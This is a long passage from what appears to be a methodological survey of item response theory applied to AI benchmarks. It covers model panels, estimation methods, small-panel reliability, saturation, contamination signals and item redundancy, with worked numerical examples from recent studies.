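The analyst also has to decide what counts as an item. On tests of AI agents, Stanford AIMS Lab notes, the item is a whole episode of many steps, and scoring it may require restoring and checking the computer environment. An item can also be an entire dataset. *MTEB-BR* (Stekel, 2026) adapted IRT to 22 tasks for Brazilian Portuguese text embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as numbers. Its matrix covers 93 models and 22 items, so it has more respondents than items, as a school test usually does. Search tasks had discriminations between 1.49 and 2.05, compared with 0.67 to 1.22 for tasks that group similar texts.

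Using whole tasks as items gives steadier scores, but a task's average hides any faulty questions. Tasks can also overlap. Two of Stekel's use the same sentence pairs with different labels, which makes the assumption of local independence less plausible. Stekel had already dropped candidate tasks with low discrimination, and warns that this biases the published values upward.

Missing answers can make comparisons between models misleading even when every recorded score is accurate. Suppose a benchmark starts with 100 easy items and later adds 100 hard ones. An old model took only the first version and solved 80 items. A new model took all 200 items and solved 95 easy ones and 50 hard ones. The old model's average is 80% and the new model's is 72.5%, although the new model did better on the easy items, which are the only ones both attempted. Filling the blanks with zeros lowers the old model's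 average to 40%, which unfairly penalizes it for items it never attempted. IRT software can leave the blanks out of the calculation and compare the two models through the items they share.

Ignoring blanks works only if, given the model's ability and the item's difficulty, the reason for a blank is unrelated to whether the model would have answered correctly. Blanks due to release dates usually meet this condition, but those due to refusals or timeouts don't, and ignoring them would overestimate the model's ability.

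The SWE-bench leaderboard counts a task without a submitted solution as a failure. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, kept this convention when fitting IRT to the leaderboard's results. Bulut also compared each run's task-level results with its total, where the submitters had reported one. Two of these 41 runs had broken files. One had a reported success rate of 69.6%, but its file marked every task as unsolved. The remaining 127 runs had no reported total to check against.

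### Who is in the panel

IRT software usually treats test-takers as independent, but AI models often aren't, because many are built from other models. A fine-tune is an existing model after extra training, and a merge combines the weights of several models. Both inherit much of the original models' knowledge, along with their weaknesses.

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) analysed 1,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. The 1,000 entries contained only 869 distinct sets of weights and 50 combinations of base family and size. A formula from survey statistics estimates how much this overlap reduces the effective sample size. If *n* models fall into equal groups of *m*, and *r* is the correlation between group members' answers to an item after accounting for ability, the effective sample size is about n/(1 + (m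 − 1)r) independent models. For 50 groups of 20, that is 345 models when *r* is 0.1, 95 when it is 0.5 and 50 when it is 1.

According to the paper, the redundancy is harmless for item parameters at this scale. Item difficulties estimated separately from two random halves of the panel, each with 500 models, correlated at 0.992. This is good evidence that 500 models are enough to estimate difficulty reliably for this mix of families, but weaker evidence for other mixes, since members of the same family landed in both halves.

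Related models can also distort discrimination estimates. Suppose the responses come from 20 fine-tunes of one strong base model and 20 unrelated weaker models. The base model happened to memorise an obscure fact during training, so all 20 fine-tunes get the question about it right, while only five of the weaker models do. The item appears to separate strong models from weak ones very well, but the 20 correct answers from the strong models are not independent evidence, because they all result from the same chance memorisation.

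Agent leaderboards have the same problem in another form, because several rows may share a language model or a scaffold. Bulut's remedy is to write the ability of each run as a sum:

θ = model effect + scaffold effect + effect of the particular pair

The fit then estimates how much of the variation in ability comes from the model, the scaffold and the specific pairing of the two. Across 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of 500 tasks, the model accounted for 53%, the scaffold for 38% and the pairing for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so the data could barely separate the effects of model and scaffold. Among 35 runs where models and scaffolds were crossed, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%, with an interval for the model's share from 54% to 93%. An analyst could treat fine-tunes similarly, with one effect for the base model and another for each descendant.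 This would account for the ability that related models share, but not for chance similarities in their responses to a particular question.

The meaning of the item parameters also depends on which models are in the panel. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) used more than 100 instruction-tuned models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters. A high discrimination in that study means that an item separates small models from one another, but the strongest current models might all solve it.

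### Likelihood, with abilities fitted or averaged out

Most fitting methods start from the likelihood, the probability of the whole response matrix under the formula. If answers are independent once ability is known, the likelihood is the product of *P* for every correct answer and 1 − *P* for every wrong one.

Joint maximum likelihood searches for the abilities and item parameters that make the observed responses most probable. The software typically alternates between improving the ability estimates with the item parameters held fixed and doing the reverse. The method is easy to understand, but its estimates can be wrong however many models there are.

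Suppose a test has only two items, with true difficulties of −0.5 and 0.5 under the 1PL. Models that solve both or neither provide no information about the gap between them. Among the models that solve exactly one, 73% solve the easier one. Joint maximum likelihood estimates the ability of each of these models as 0, halfway between the two items. For a model of that ability to have a 73% chance of solving the easier item, the item's difficulty must be −1. By the same reasoning, the harder item's estimate is 1, so the estimates are twice as far apart as the true difficulties. Adding more models doesn't fix this, because each one adds another unknown ability.

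The distortion in estimated difficulties shrinks as the number of items grows, so it is small on a large benchmark. But models and items play symmetric roles in the 1PL, so estimated abilities are distorted when there are few models, as there are in AI panels. With only two models, the estimated gap between their abilities is twice the true gap, even with unlimited items. With 12 models, estimated gaps are about 9% too wide.

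Marginal maximum likelihood estimates the item parameters first and each model's ability afterward. It assumes that abilities follow some distribution, usually a bell curve, and averages the likelihood over it. The software computes this average on a grid of ability values. Suppose the grid has points at −1, 0 and 1 with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and a model has solved two items of difficulty 0. The probabilities that the model is at −1, 0 and 1 are then 0.07, 0.45 and 0.48. The software counts the model as those fractions of a model at each point, refits every item's curve to the fractional counts, and repeats the process until the estimates stop changing.

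The computation grows quickly with the number of abilities, because a grid of 20 points for one ability becomes 8,000 points for three. The assumed bell curve may also fit poorly, because the abilities in a panel of a few frontier models and many small ones may form two clusters with nothing in between.

### Sampling and approximation

Both methods of maximum likelihood give one best value for each unknown, while Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) gives a range. MCMC starts with a prior, which states which values are plausible before seeing the data. It then draws thousands of complete sets of parameters, sampling each region of values in proportion to its probability given the prior and the answers. If an item's discrimination ranges from 0.3 to 3 across the draws, the analyst knows not to rely on it. According to *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020), the computation required grows at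 least in proportion to the number of unknowns, which can make MCMC impractical for datasets with millions of answers.

Variational inference replaces the sampling with an optimisation. It gives each unknown a simple distribution, such as a bell curve with an adjustable centre and width, and adjusts these distributions until together they are as close as possible to the one MCMC would sample. This is much faster, but the simple distributions can miss how the unknowns depend on one another and are often too narrow.

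Researchers adopted variational inference for language benchmarks because they expected datasets to grow too large for the older method, marginal maximum likelihood. *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019) first compared the two methods on existing human data, then replaced the human test-takers with a crowd of neural networks.

When Dhar and colleagues fit the 2PL and 3PL with variational inference, the prior overwhelmed the evidence from about 100 models. For these fits, they instead searched for the single most probable set of parameters. They kept variational inference for the 1PL, where the two approaches agreed closely.

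### A neural estimator and its accuracy

Zhou and colleagues built a neural alternative called PSN-IRT, short for Pseudo-Siamese Network for IRT. A Siamese network has two identical halves that share weights, whereas the halves of PSN-IRT are similar in structure but separate. One half takes a code that identifies an AI model and outputs the model's ability. The other takes a code that identifies an item and outputs the item's difficulty, discrimination, floor and ceiling. Each half has three layers, and a final step puts all five numbers into the 4PL formula to predict the chance of a correct answer. Training adjusts both halves together so that the predictions match the recorded answers as closely as possible.

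The code for an item contains no information about its wording. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the code with a numerical summary of the question's text, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 78.1%. They suggest that questions with similar wording don't necessarily behave similarly as test items.

The methods were first compared on how well they predicted answers held out of the fit. AUC, a measure of such predictions, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen wrong one. The methods were also compared by splitting the test data in two, ranking the 12 models on each half and checking how well the rankings agreed. This agreement was reported as a correlation, which is easy to convert into the number of pairs that changed order because 12 models form only 66 pairs.

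| Method | Formula | Accuracy | AUC | Pairs in a different order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 4PL | 72.1% | 0.701 | 1 |
| MCMC | 4PL | 70.7% | 0.728 | 1 |
| Variational inference | 4PL | 72.0% | 0.694 | 3 |
| VIBO, a variant of variational inference | 4PL | 71.9% | 0.706 | 1 |
| Deep-IRT, an earlier neural method | 1PL | 79.7% | 0.852 | 1 |
| PSN-IRT | 4PL | 80.0% | 0.849 | 0 |

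Both neural methods, PSN-IRT and Deep-IRT, predicted answers clearly better than the others. The two performed about equally well, and PSN-IRT's perfect ranking agreement puts it ahead by only one pair of models. The comparison gives little evidence about whether PSN-IRT recovers the right floors, ceilings and discriminations, because nobody knows the true values for a real benchmark and Deep-IRT, which extends the 1PL, predicted the answers about as well.

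### Twelve answers for four parameters

The small number of answers per parameter is more concerning. Twelve models answering 41,871 items give 502,452 answers. With four parameters for each item and one for each model, there are 167,496 parameters to estimate. That is about three answers per parameter, before setting any aside for testing. A school exam with 2,000 pupils and the same formula would have 500 answers for each item parameter.

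The four parameters also depend on different parts of the panel. Zhou and colleagues chose eight strong models and added four weaker ones, because a panel of strong models alone would hide differences between items. The estimate of an item's floor therefore depends on about four answers. If the true floor is 0.25, four answers estimate it with a standard error of 22 percentage points. If the true ceiling is 0.90, the eight strong models' answers estimate it with a standard error of about 11 points.

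Discrimination has no best estimate when every strong model solves an item and every weak one fails it. Suppose that the weak models all have an ability of −2 and the strong ones an ability of 1. Under the 2PL with a difficulty of −0.5, the probability of these responses is 0.09 when the discrimination is 1, 0.56 when it is 2 and 0.97 when it is 4, and it keeps rising towards 1 as discrimination increases. If the curve is steep enough, nearly any difficulty between the two groups' abilities fits just as well. Software can add a prior or a penalty to keep the estimate finite, but the reported discrimination then depends on that prior or penalty as much as on the answers.

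A penalty on the discriminations may not be enough to stabilise a 2PL. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) fitted a 2PL to 15 models with a penalty that pulled discriminations towards 1. The discriminations stayed reasonable, with a maximum of 1.70, but the fit never converged. Abilities ran from −15.9 to 11.1 and difficulties from −31.9 to 25.2. Since only the product a(θ − b) matters, the optimiser could offset low discriminations by stretching the ability scale. A 1PL fitted to the same responses converged and kept the models' order intact. The paper gives 200 test-takers as the conventional minimum for a stable 2PL.

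Some of this follows from the formula, regardless of the software. The table gives approximate standard errors for an item with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, assuming abilities are known exactly and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Models in the panel | Standard error of difficulty | Standard error of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
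| 100 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

With 12 models, the estimate for an item whose true discrimination is 1 could easily fall anywhere from about −0.5 to 2.5, so a good item could get a negative estimate and look miskeyed.

Zhou and colleagues tested the stability of their item parameters by retraining PSN-IRT on random subsets of 30%, 50% and 70% of the items and comparing the results with the full fit. The correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.95 for difficulty and from 0.74 to 0.82 for discrimination. But every item kept answers from the same 12 models, so the test doesn't measure the uncertainty in the table above, which comes from the panel of models.

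PSN-IRT also reports each parameter as a single number with no margin of error. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) adds a margin of error after training by replacing the fixed weights in the final layer of each half of the network with a bell-shaped distribution around them, wider where the data constrain the weights less. The paper checks the resulting uncertainty against held-out answers and argues that it matters most for items with few contrasting responses, which are likely to include many of the easy items when most models in the panel are strong.

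### Testing the estimators on simulated benchmarks

The most direct way to test an estimator is to simulate responses from known parameters and check whether the estimator recovers them. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare marginal maximum likelihood, MCMC, variational inference and the neural pseudo-Siamese estimator across 18,000 simulation conditions. The study generated response matrices under three common IRT models, using item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks to keep the simulations realistic.

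No estimator worked well in every setting. The classical ones could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable ones ran, but could give unreliable item parameters and even unreliable model rankings when the panel of models was small or its abilities weren't normally distributed. AI panels often have both problems, and analysts are most likely to need the scalable methods on the benchmarks with the most items. The fact that a fit finishes without an error message is therefore no evidence that its estimates are right.

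Bulut reports that, in the same study, item parameters were recovered poorly from panels of 30. Jiang and colleagues recommend a simulation check. The analyst fits the model to the real matrix, treats the estimates as true, generates new matrices with the same number of models and items, and refits the model to them. If the refitted discriminations bear little resemblance to the ones used to generate the data, there is little reason to trust the original discrimination estimates.

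Bulut followed this advice with simulated leaderboards of 15 language models and 6 scaffolds, in which 30% or 60% of the 90 possible pairs had results, giving panels of about 27 or 54 runs. All 160 fits converged, and the estimated difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. This is consistent with the warning about panels of 30, because Bulut's formula has no discrimination to estimate and a high correlation can coexist with sizeable errors on single items. The true difficulties had a standard deviation of 1.5. If each estimate were off by 0.4, the typical error for 30 models in the table above, the correlation would still be about 0.97. Such a fit can sort items into easy, medium and hard, but it can't reliably show which of two similar questions is harder.

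Model rankings can be more stable than item parameters when every model answers many items. Bulut fitted both a 2PL and a one-parameter model to the SWE-bench runs. The 2PL fit the responses better, but the two sets of ability estimates correlated at 0.995.

### Using answer probabilities

One way to compensate for a small panel is to record more information from each answer. Some systems report the probability that a model gives to each option on a multiple-choice question. A binary matrix records 1 whether the model gives the correct option 51% or 98%.

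*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) fits binary answers and reported probabilities with one 2PL. Each response moves the estimates according to the difference between the response and the predicted chance of success. If the fit predicts 0.60, a correct binary answer gives a difference of +0.40 and pushes the ability estimate up. A reported probability of 0.51 gives −0.09 and pushes it slightly down. The software alternates between estimating abilities and items, as in joint maximum likelihood, and rescales after each round. It can settle on a solution that isn't the best overall.

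In the simulations, adding models with probability responses improved the item estimates more efficiently than adding models with binary responses. When the panel already had precise probability data, adding noisier binary responses with equal weight could make the estimates worse.

The method assumes that a reported probability and the average of many binary answers measure the same thing. This is plausible when the prompts match and the model answers without reasoning first. A model that reasons before answering has no comparable probability, because its choice depends on reasoning it hasn't yet written, and some companies don't release probabilities at all. The method is therefore hardest to apply to many of the strongest models. When Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU probabilities from the Open LLM Leaderboard with binary answers from HELM, another public collection of benchmark results,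 ability estimates shifted systematically between the two sources. Differences in evaluation procedure, rather than in the models, could cause such a shift.

Takayama and Shimizu point out that asking the same model many times reduces the noise in its response without adding an independent respondent. Repetition is therefore not a substitute for a larger panel.

### Stability across panels and languages

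*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for small panels. It estimated difficulties from 12 models on mathematics and coding benchmarks, then refitted them 12 times, leaving out a different model each time. On every benchmark, the average correlation with the original difficulties was at least 0.97, so no single model was driving the results. However, high agreement was likely because each refit used 11 of the original 12 models, and the check covered only difficulty.

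Dhar and colleagues tested whether items keep their parameters when translated. They used the Multilingual GSM benchmark (MGSM), which has 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and Global MMLU, with 400 questions in each of seven languages. About 100 models answered each benchmark. They fitted the 1PL, 2PL and 3PL separately for each language and, on Global MMLU, for each subject area, making 159 fits in total. They correlated the rank order of the items between each pair of languages.

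| Parameter | MGSM, mean correlation | Global MMLU, mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, 1PL | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Difficulty, 2PL | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Difficulty, 3PL | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Floor, 3PL | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Discrimination | about 0.10 | about 0.10 |

Problems that were hard in one language tended to be hard in others, especially related ones. Under the 1PL, difficulties on MGSM correlated at 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. Discrimination barely carried over. An item's discrimination rank on MGSM varied across languages with an average standard deviation of 67 places out of 250, compared with about 72 if the items were shuffled at random.

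Poor estimates could produce the same pattern, so the researchers split the panel of AI models in half within each language and refitted the 2PL and 3PL to each half. The halves agreed strongly, which suggests real differences between the language versions. Since the AI models came from one leaderboard and many probably shared ancestors, some of that agreement may come from related models appearing in both halves.

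The researchers also used the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty ranks to align each language's scale with English, then looked for other items that were easier or harder than this alignment predicted. The changes in difficulty were concentrated in specific items rather than spread evenly across each language. On Global MMLU, difficulty was more consistent for science and medicine than for subjects such as business and the humanities, perhaps because translation alters facts and formulas less.

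The choice of formula strongly affected which items seemed worth keeping. The researchers ranked the MGSM items by information at average ability and kept the top half under each formula. They measured the overlap between two selections as the number of items in both divided by the number in either, which would be about 0.33 for two random halves. The median overlap was 0.92 between the 2PL and 3PL selections, but 0.40 between the 1PL and 2PL selections, because the 2PL selections depended mostly on discrimination, the parameter that changed most between languages.

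## Finding saturated and uninformative questions

The search for items that no longer help to compare models follows the same steps for any formula or panel. The analyst sets aside the items that all models pass or all models fail, fits a curve to each remaining item, and then computes the item's information and the slope of its curve at the ability of the strongest models.

### Items with no variation

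A question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, cannot separate any two of them. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) counted such questions in a benchmark of 406 questions on Indian financial regulation. All 12 models answered 143 questions correctly and none answered another 5 correctly, so 148 questions (36.5%) separated no pair of models. A question that 11 of the 12 models get right is still somewhat useful, because it separates the remaining model from the other 11, or 11 of the 66 possible pairs. One band of 134 questions, a third of the benchmark, accounted for 68.9% of the separation.

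Larger and more varied panels of models leave fewer uninformative items. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and had to drop only 188 of 5,255 items for lack of variation or valid answers.

Items that every model gets right or every model gets wrong can spoil the fit, because their estimated difficulty drifts towards minus or plus infinity. Items whose results vary but are unrelated to ability also cause problems. In simulations reported in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), the widely used IRT package mirt returned no estimates when 40% or more of the items had zero discrimination.

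An item left out of the fit can stay in the benchmark, because items that all of today's models fail may distinguish between next year's models. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes the informative part of a benchmark as "local to the moving frontier".

### Headroom at the top ability

For the 4PL, an item's headroom, the slope of its curve at the best model's ability, is

a(P − c)(d − P)/(d − c)

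An item's discrimination describes its curve near the item's own difficulty, which may be far from the abilities of the models of interest. For example, two items could both have a discrimination of 1.5, a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, but difficulties of 0 and 3.5. For a best model at θ = 4, the slope on the first item is 0.0037, so an improvement of 0.1 in θ raises the probability of a correct answer by about 0.04 percentage points. On the second item, the slope is 0.33 and the same improvement raises the probability by about 3 points.

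Lists of the "best" items also need checking on models that weren't used to choose them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their panel of models in half, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and refitted them in the other. The items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, because many had ranked highest partly by luck. Priors that made estimates less extreme raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

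### Saturated for which models

Because headroom and information depend on ability, an item is saturated only relative to some group of models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that several leading models score above 90% on MMLU, and that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on it or on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Indian models have their strongest results on these two tests, so the tests are still useful for comparing those models with one another. The paper adds that a developer may leave out a benchmark because of cost or marketing, so a missing score does not prove saturation.

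*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) counts an item as saturated if the three strongest models of the previous half-year all solve it, so the set of saturated items is updated every six months. The study tested whether the full record of how a model solved saturated items could predict its ability on harder ones. A language model that compared these records in pairs had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for assigning every new model the average ability of the older ones. Saturated items can therefore still provide evidence about ability, but a matrix of zeros and ones doesn't record it. The method failed when models changed in kind, underestimating the mathematics ability of the first reasoning models of early 2025 by 2.1 to 3.0 units.

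*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a whole benchmark saturated when the leading models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone has achieved. If the leading models are bunched together at a low score, the benchmark has stagnated and may become useful again after a technical advance. The paper's saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the paper classes as high or very high saturation.

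That count depends heavily on how the paper computes the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, it treats a test as having only the square root of its actual number of questions. If the first and fifth models score 92% and 90% on 1,000 questions, the index is 0.93, or "very high", but it would be 0.09, or "low", if all 1,000 questions counted. Akhtar and colleagues computed the index both ways, and only 18.3% of the 60 benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories. The benchmarks' order hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so the study is better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many are saturated.

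A fitted difficulty scale can also show that a benchmark is not saturated. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of 820 tasks that combine several cognitive skills, many items had difficulties above the strongest system's ability of about 1.63. A wrong answer key can also make an item look hard, but nearly all models wrote longer reasoning on the higher-difficulty items, which is some evidence that those items really are harder.

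### Eleven benchmarks and 12 models

Zhou and colleagues ran the broadest survey of this kind, applying their neural estimator PSN-IRT to 41,871 items. They posted the study in May 2025 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2026. The strongest models they tested, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5, are now old. The table lists the average item parameters for each benchmark, from hardest to easiest.

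| Benchmark | Content | Difficulty | Discrimination | Floor | Ceiling | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheoremQA | University-level theorems | 0.65 | 1.07 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.0145 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 0.27 | 1.45 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.0089 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate science, multiple choice | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.0142 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | −0.24 | 1.58 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.0054 |
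| MBPP | Short programs | −0.35 | 1.36 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.0071 |
| BIG-bench Hard | Selected BIG-bench tasks | −0.60 | 1.38 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.0057 |
| HumanEval | Short programs | −0.64 | 1.45 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.0046 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | −0.79 | 1.53 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.0038 |
| MMLU | 57 subjects, multiple choice | −0.84 | 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.0067 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the next sentence | −1.04 | 1.29 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.0047 |
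| ARC-C | School science, multiple choice | −1.16 | 1.28 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.0041 |

Headroom was low everywhere. Even on TheoremQA, a model with an ability 0.1 units above the leader's would gain only about 0.15 percentage points. This is because the difficulty of nearly all the items is more than two units away from the ability of the strongest models.

MATH had the steepest curves on average but little headroom, because its curves rise at ability levels well below those of the strongest models. GPQA Diamond had the flattest curves and almost the most headroom. When Zhou and colleagues picked items by discrimination (the steepness of the curve) alone, the strong models scored almost identically.

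A test with less headroom per question can still be more precise overall if it has enough questions. The average information per question was 0.0014 on GPQA Diamond and 0.0008 on MMLU. If these averages refer to the strongest models, as their size suggests, and the questions are independent, the standard error for such a model is 1.9 on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions and 0.3 on MMLU's 14,042.

The low ceilings are harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues attribute those of TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond to flawed questions, such as underspecified or overly broad ones. But a low ceiling cannot be distinguished from high difficulty unless the panel includes stronger models. A model at θ = 3 has a 47% chance of success on an item with TheoremQA's average parameters. It has the same chance on an item with the same discrimination and floor but a ceiling of 1 and a difficulty of 3.3. For a weak model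 at θ = −1, the chances are 15% and 10%, a difference too small to detect with four weak models. Yet the headroom at θ = 3 is 0.03 for the first item and 0.24 for the second.

The benchmarks therefore appear to lack hard questions partly because the 4PL fit attributed strong models' failures to low ceilings rather than to difficulty. Under the 4PL, a model's expected score on a benchmark cannot exceed the average ceiling of its questions, which was 64% for GPQA Diamond. Leading models have since scored above 90% on GPQA Diamond, so many of its questions with low ceilings were hard rather than flawed.

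A panel of 12 models can support broad comparisons between benchmarks, such as ARC-C being much easier than TheoremQA, because averaging over hundreds of items removes much of the noise in each estimate. Averaging does not remove errors from the choice of models, because all the items share them. Claims about the floor or ceiling of a single question need far more models. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) does not use IRT, on the grounds that it typically needs at least 300 models with independent answers.

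### High floors and contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data. Zhou and colleagues found many questions with unusually high floors, which they treat as a warning of contamination. One, a psychology question with a floor of 0.75, states that electrical stimulation of the brain can bring back long-lost memories and asks what this suggests about forgetting. The answer is retrieval failure. They note that the question is available online.

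Contamination is only one possible cause of such a floor. The averages for ARC-C, HellaSwag and MMLU are between 0.24 and 0.26, about what blind guessing among four options would give, so only the outliers need an explanation beyond guessing. Their wrong options may be easy to rule out. According to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), obvious wrong options can lift the floor above chance. This is plausible for the psychology question, because a memory that stimulation can bring back has neither decayed nor gone unrecorded.

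Luck could also produce a high floor, since the floor depends on about four weak models. If all four guess at random among four options, at least three will be right on about 5% of questions. On MMLU alone, that is about 700 questions with an apparent floor of 0.75 or more.

The weak models can also solve some of the questions. If all four pass an easy question because they can solve it, the panel contains no model weak enough to reveal the question's true floor. This could explain why GSM8K and HumanEval have average floors of about 0.15, although a model has almost no chance of guessing a written number or a working program. Memorisation could also explain these floors, and written-answer items are better for detecting it because guessing is unlikely to account for a correct answer.

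The floor is a poor test of contamination because it is one number for all models, whereas contamination affects particular models. If only the strong models memorised an answer, the floor would not rise. Rewording the question would be a better test, since it should lower the score of a model that had memorised the question but not of one that had ruled out silly options. Evaluators could also show the model the options without the question.

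Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with hidden questions were about as saturated as public ones. This is only weak evidence against leaked questions being the main cause of saturation, because just four of their 60 benchmarks were private.

Fixing the floor at the chance rate can make faulty questions harder to detect. In Land and Bikel's audit, which used 114 models, it harmed detection more than any other constraint they tried. On the safety benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a 3PL or 4PL never scored better than the 2PL on a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters. Most of those items ask for a free response, so they are hard to answer correctly by guessing.

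### MMLU and MMLU-Pro

MMLU-Pro is a revision of MMLU with up to ten options per question instead of four, more careful question selection, and expert review. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* uses the OpenEval archive to check whether the revision worked. It compares 567 MMLU items, answered by 66 models from before November 2023, with 1,000 MMLU-Pro items, answered by 72 models from after June 2024. The comparison uses the proportion correct and the item–rest correlation, neither of which requires fitting curves.

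| Proportion correct | MMLU items | MMLU-Pro items | MMLU, mean correlation | MMLU-Pro, mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 144 | 86 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 172 | 86 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 175 | 152 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 74 | 281 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 and above | 2 | 373 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The table omits 22 MMLU-Pro items with no variation. Over a third of the MMLU-Pro items were easy for the newer models, even though the test was meant to be harder than MMLU. MMLU-Pro items separated models better than MMLU items at every level of difficulty. The difference was statistically significant in all five rows except the third and the last, which has only two MMLU items.

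On a quarter of the MMLU items, fewer than 20% of the models answered correctly, which is worse than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Either most of the older models chose the same wrong option or the official answer was wrong, and the average correlation of about zero fits both explanations.

The paper tested how much the MMLU-Pro figures depend on the panel by expanding it to 122 models from 17 developers. Across 1,000 random samples of 72 models, the new estimates had an average correlation with the original ones of 0.99 for difficulty and 0.97 for discrimination. Leaving out each developer in turn changed the estimates little, and even without Qwen's 27 models, the correlations with the full-panel estimates were at least 0.99.

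These checks show that MMLU-Pro's estimates are stable across similar panels, but the two benchmarks still aren't comparable. They were given to different models, and an item–rest correlation tends to be higher when the models in the panel differ more in ability. Extra answer options also reduce lucky guesses, which raises the correlation even if the questions are otherwise no better. The paper acknowledges that the difference between the panels could explain part of the result. Giving both tests to the same models would remove that confound.

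### Questions that repeat one another

Correlations between items' residuals reveal redundancy. A residual is a model's actual result minus the chance of success that the fit predicts. Ranking items by information misses redundancy because near-copies of a good item all rank highly. The formula for the effective number of models in a panel of related ones also applies to items. If every item is equally informative and every pair has the same residual correlation *r*, *n* items provide as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. That number can never exceed 1/r, however many items contributors add.

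*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports that these correlations averaged 0.004 on HellaSwag and 0.002 on GSM8K. Only about 1% of item pairs on HellaSwag exceeded 0.20, probably because those items shared a template or topic. The paper concludes that local independence holds reasonably well. However, even averages this small matter for a large benchmark.

| Number of items | Independent items if r = 0.002 | Independent items if r = 0.004 |
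|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83 | 72 |
| 1,000 | 334 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 476 | 244 |

When *r* is 0.004, going from 1,000 items to 10,000 adds the equivalent of only 44 independent items. This is a rough guide, since real items differ in information and real correlations cluster within topics. The average residual correlation is also hard to estimate, because the abilities are estimated from the same answers, which lowers the result by about 1/(n − 1). For 1,000 items that is 0.001, about as large as the correlations being estimated.

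*BenchScope* (2026) measures redundancy for a whole benchmark instead of pairs of items. It splits the variation in the response matrix into uncorrelated components and divides 1 by the sum of their squared shares. Five equal components give a value of 5. If one component accounts for 80% of the variation and four others for 5% each, the value is about 1.5. A low value may mean that the questions overlap or that the panel is too uniform to tell different skills apart.

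### Low discrimination and narrowing

Deleting every item with low discrimination from a contributor-built benchmark could remove good questions on subjects with few items, such as coding in a test that is mostly mathematics. The remaining items would correlate more strongly with one another, so the benchmark's consistency statistics would improve even though it covered less.

Truong and colleagues derive the approximate covariance between two items that test different abilities. If one item needs only mathematics and has discrimination a₁, the other needs only coding and has discrimination a₂, and the two abilities have correlation ρ across the panel, the covariance is roughly proportional to a₁a₂ρ. It is about zero when the abilities are unrelated, even if both items are excellent, and positive when models that are better at mathematics also tend to be better at coding. A clearly negative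 correlation between the items is therefore more suspicious than a weak one, unless the two abilities are themselves negatively correlated.

Some abilities are negatively correlated. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward a model for refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard rewards it for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that ability on OR-Bench-Hard correlated between −0.67 and −0.77 with ability on the other two. If all three shared a single scale dominated by refusal, many OR-Bench-Hard items would probably have negative discrimination. Deleting those items would leave a test on which a model could get full marks by refusing everything.

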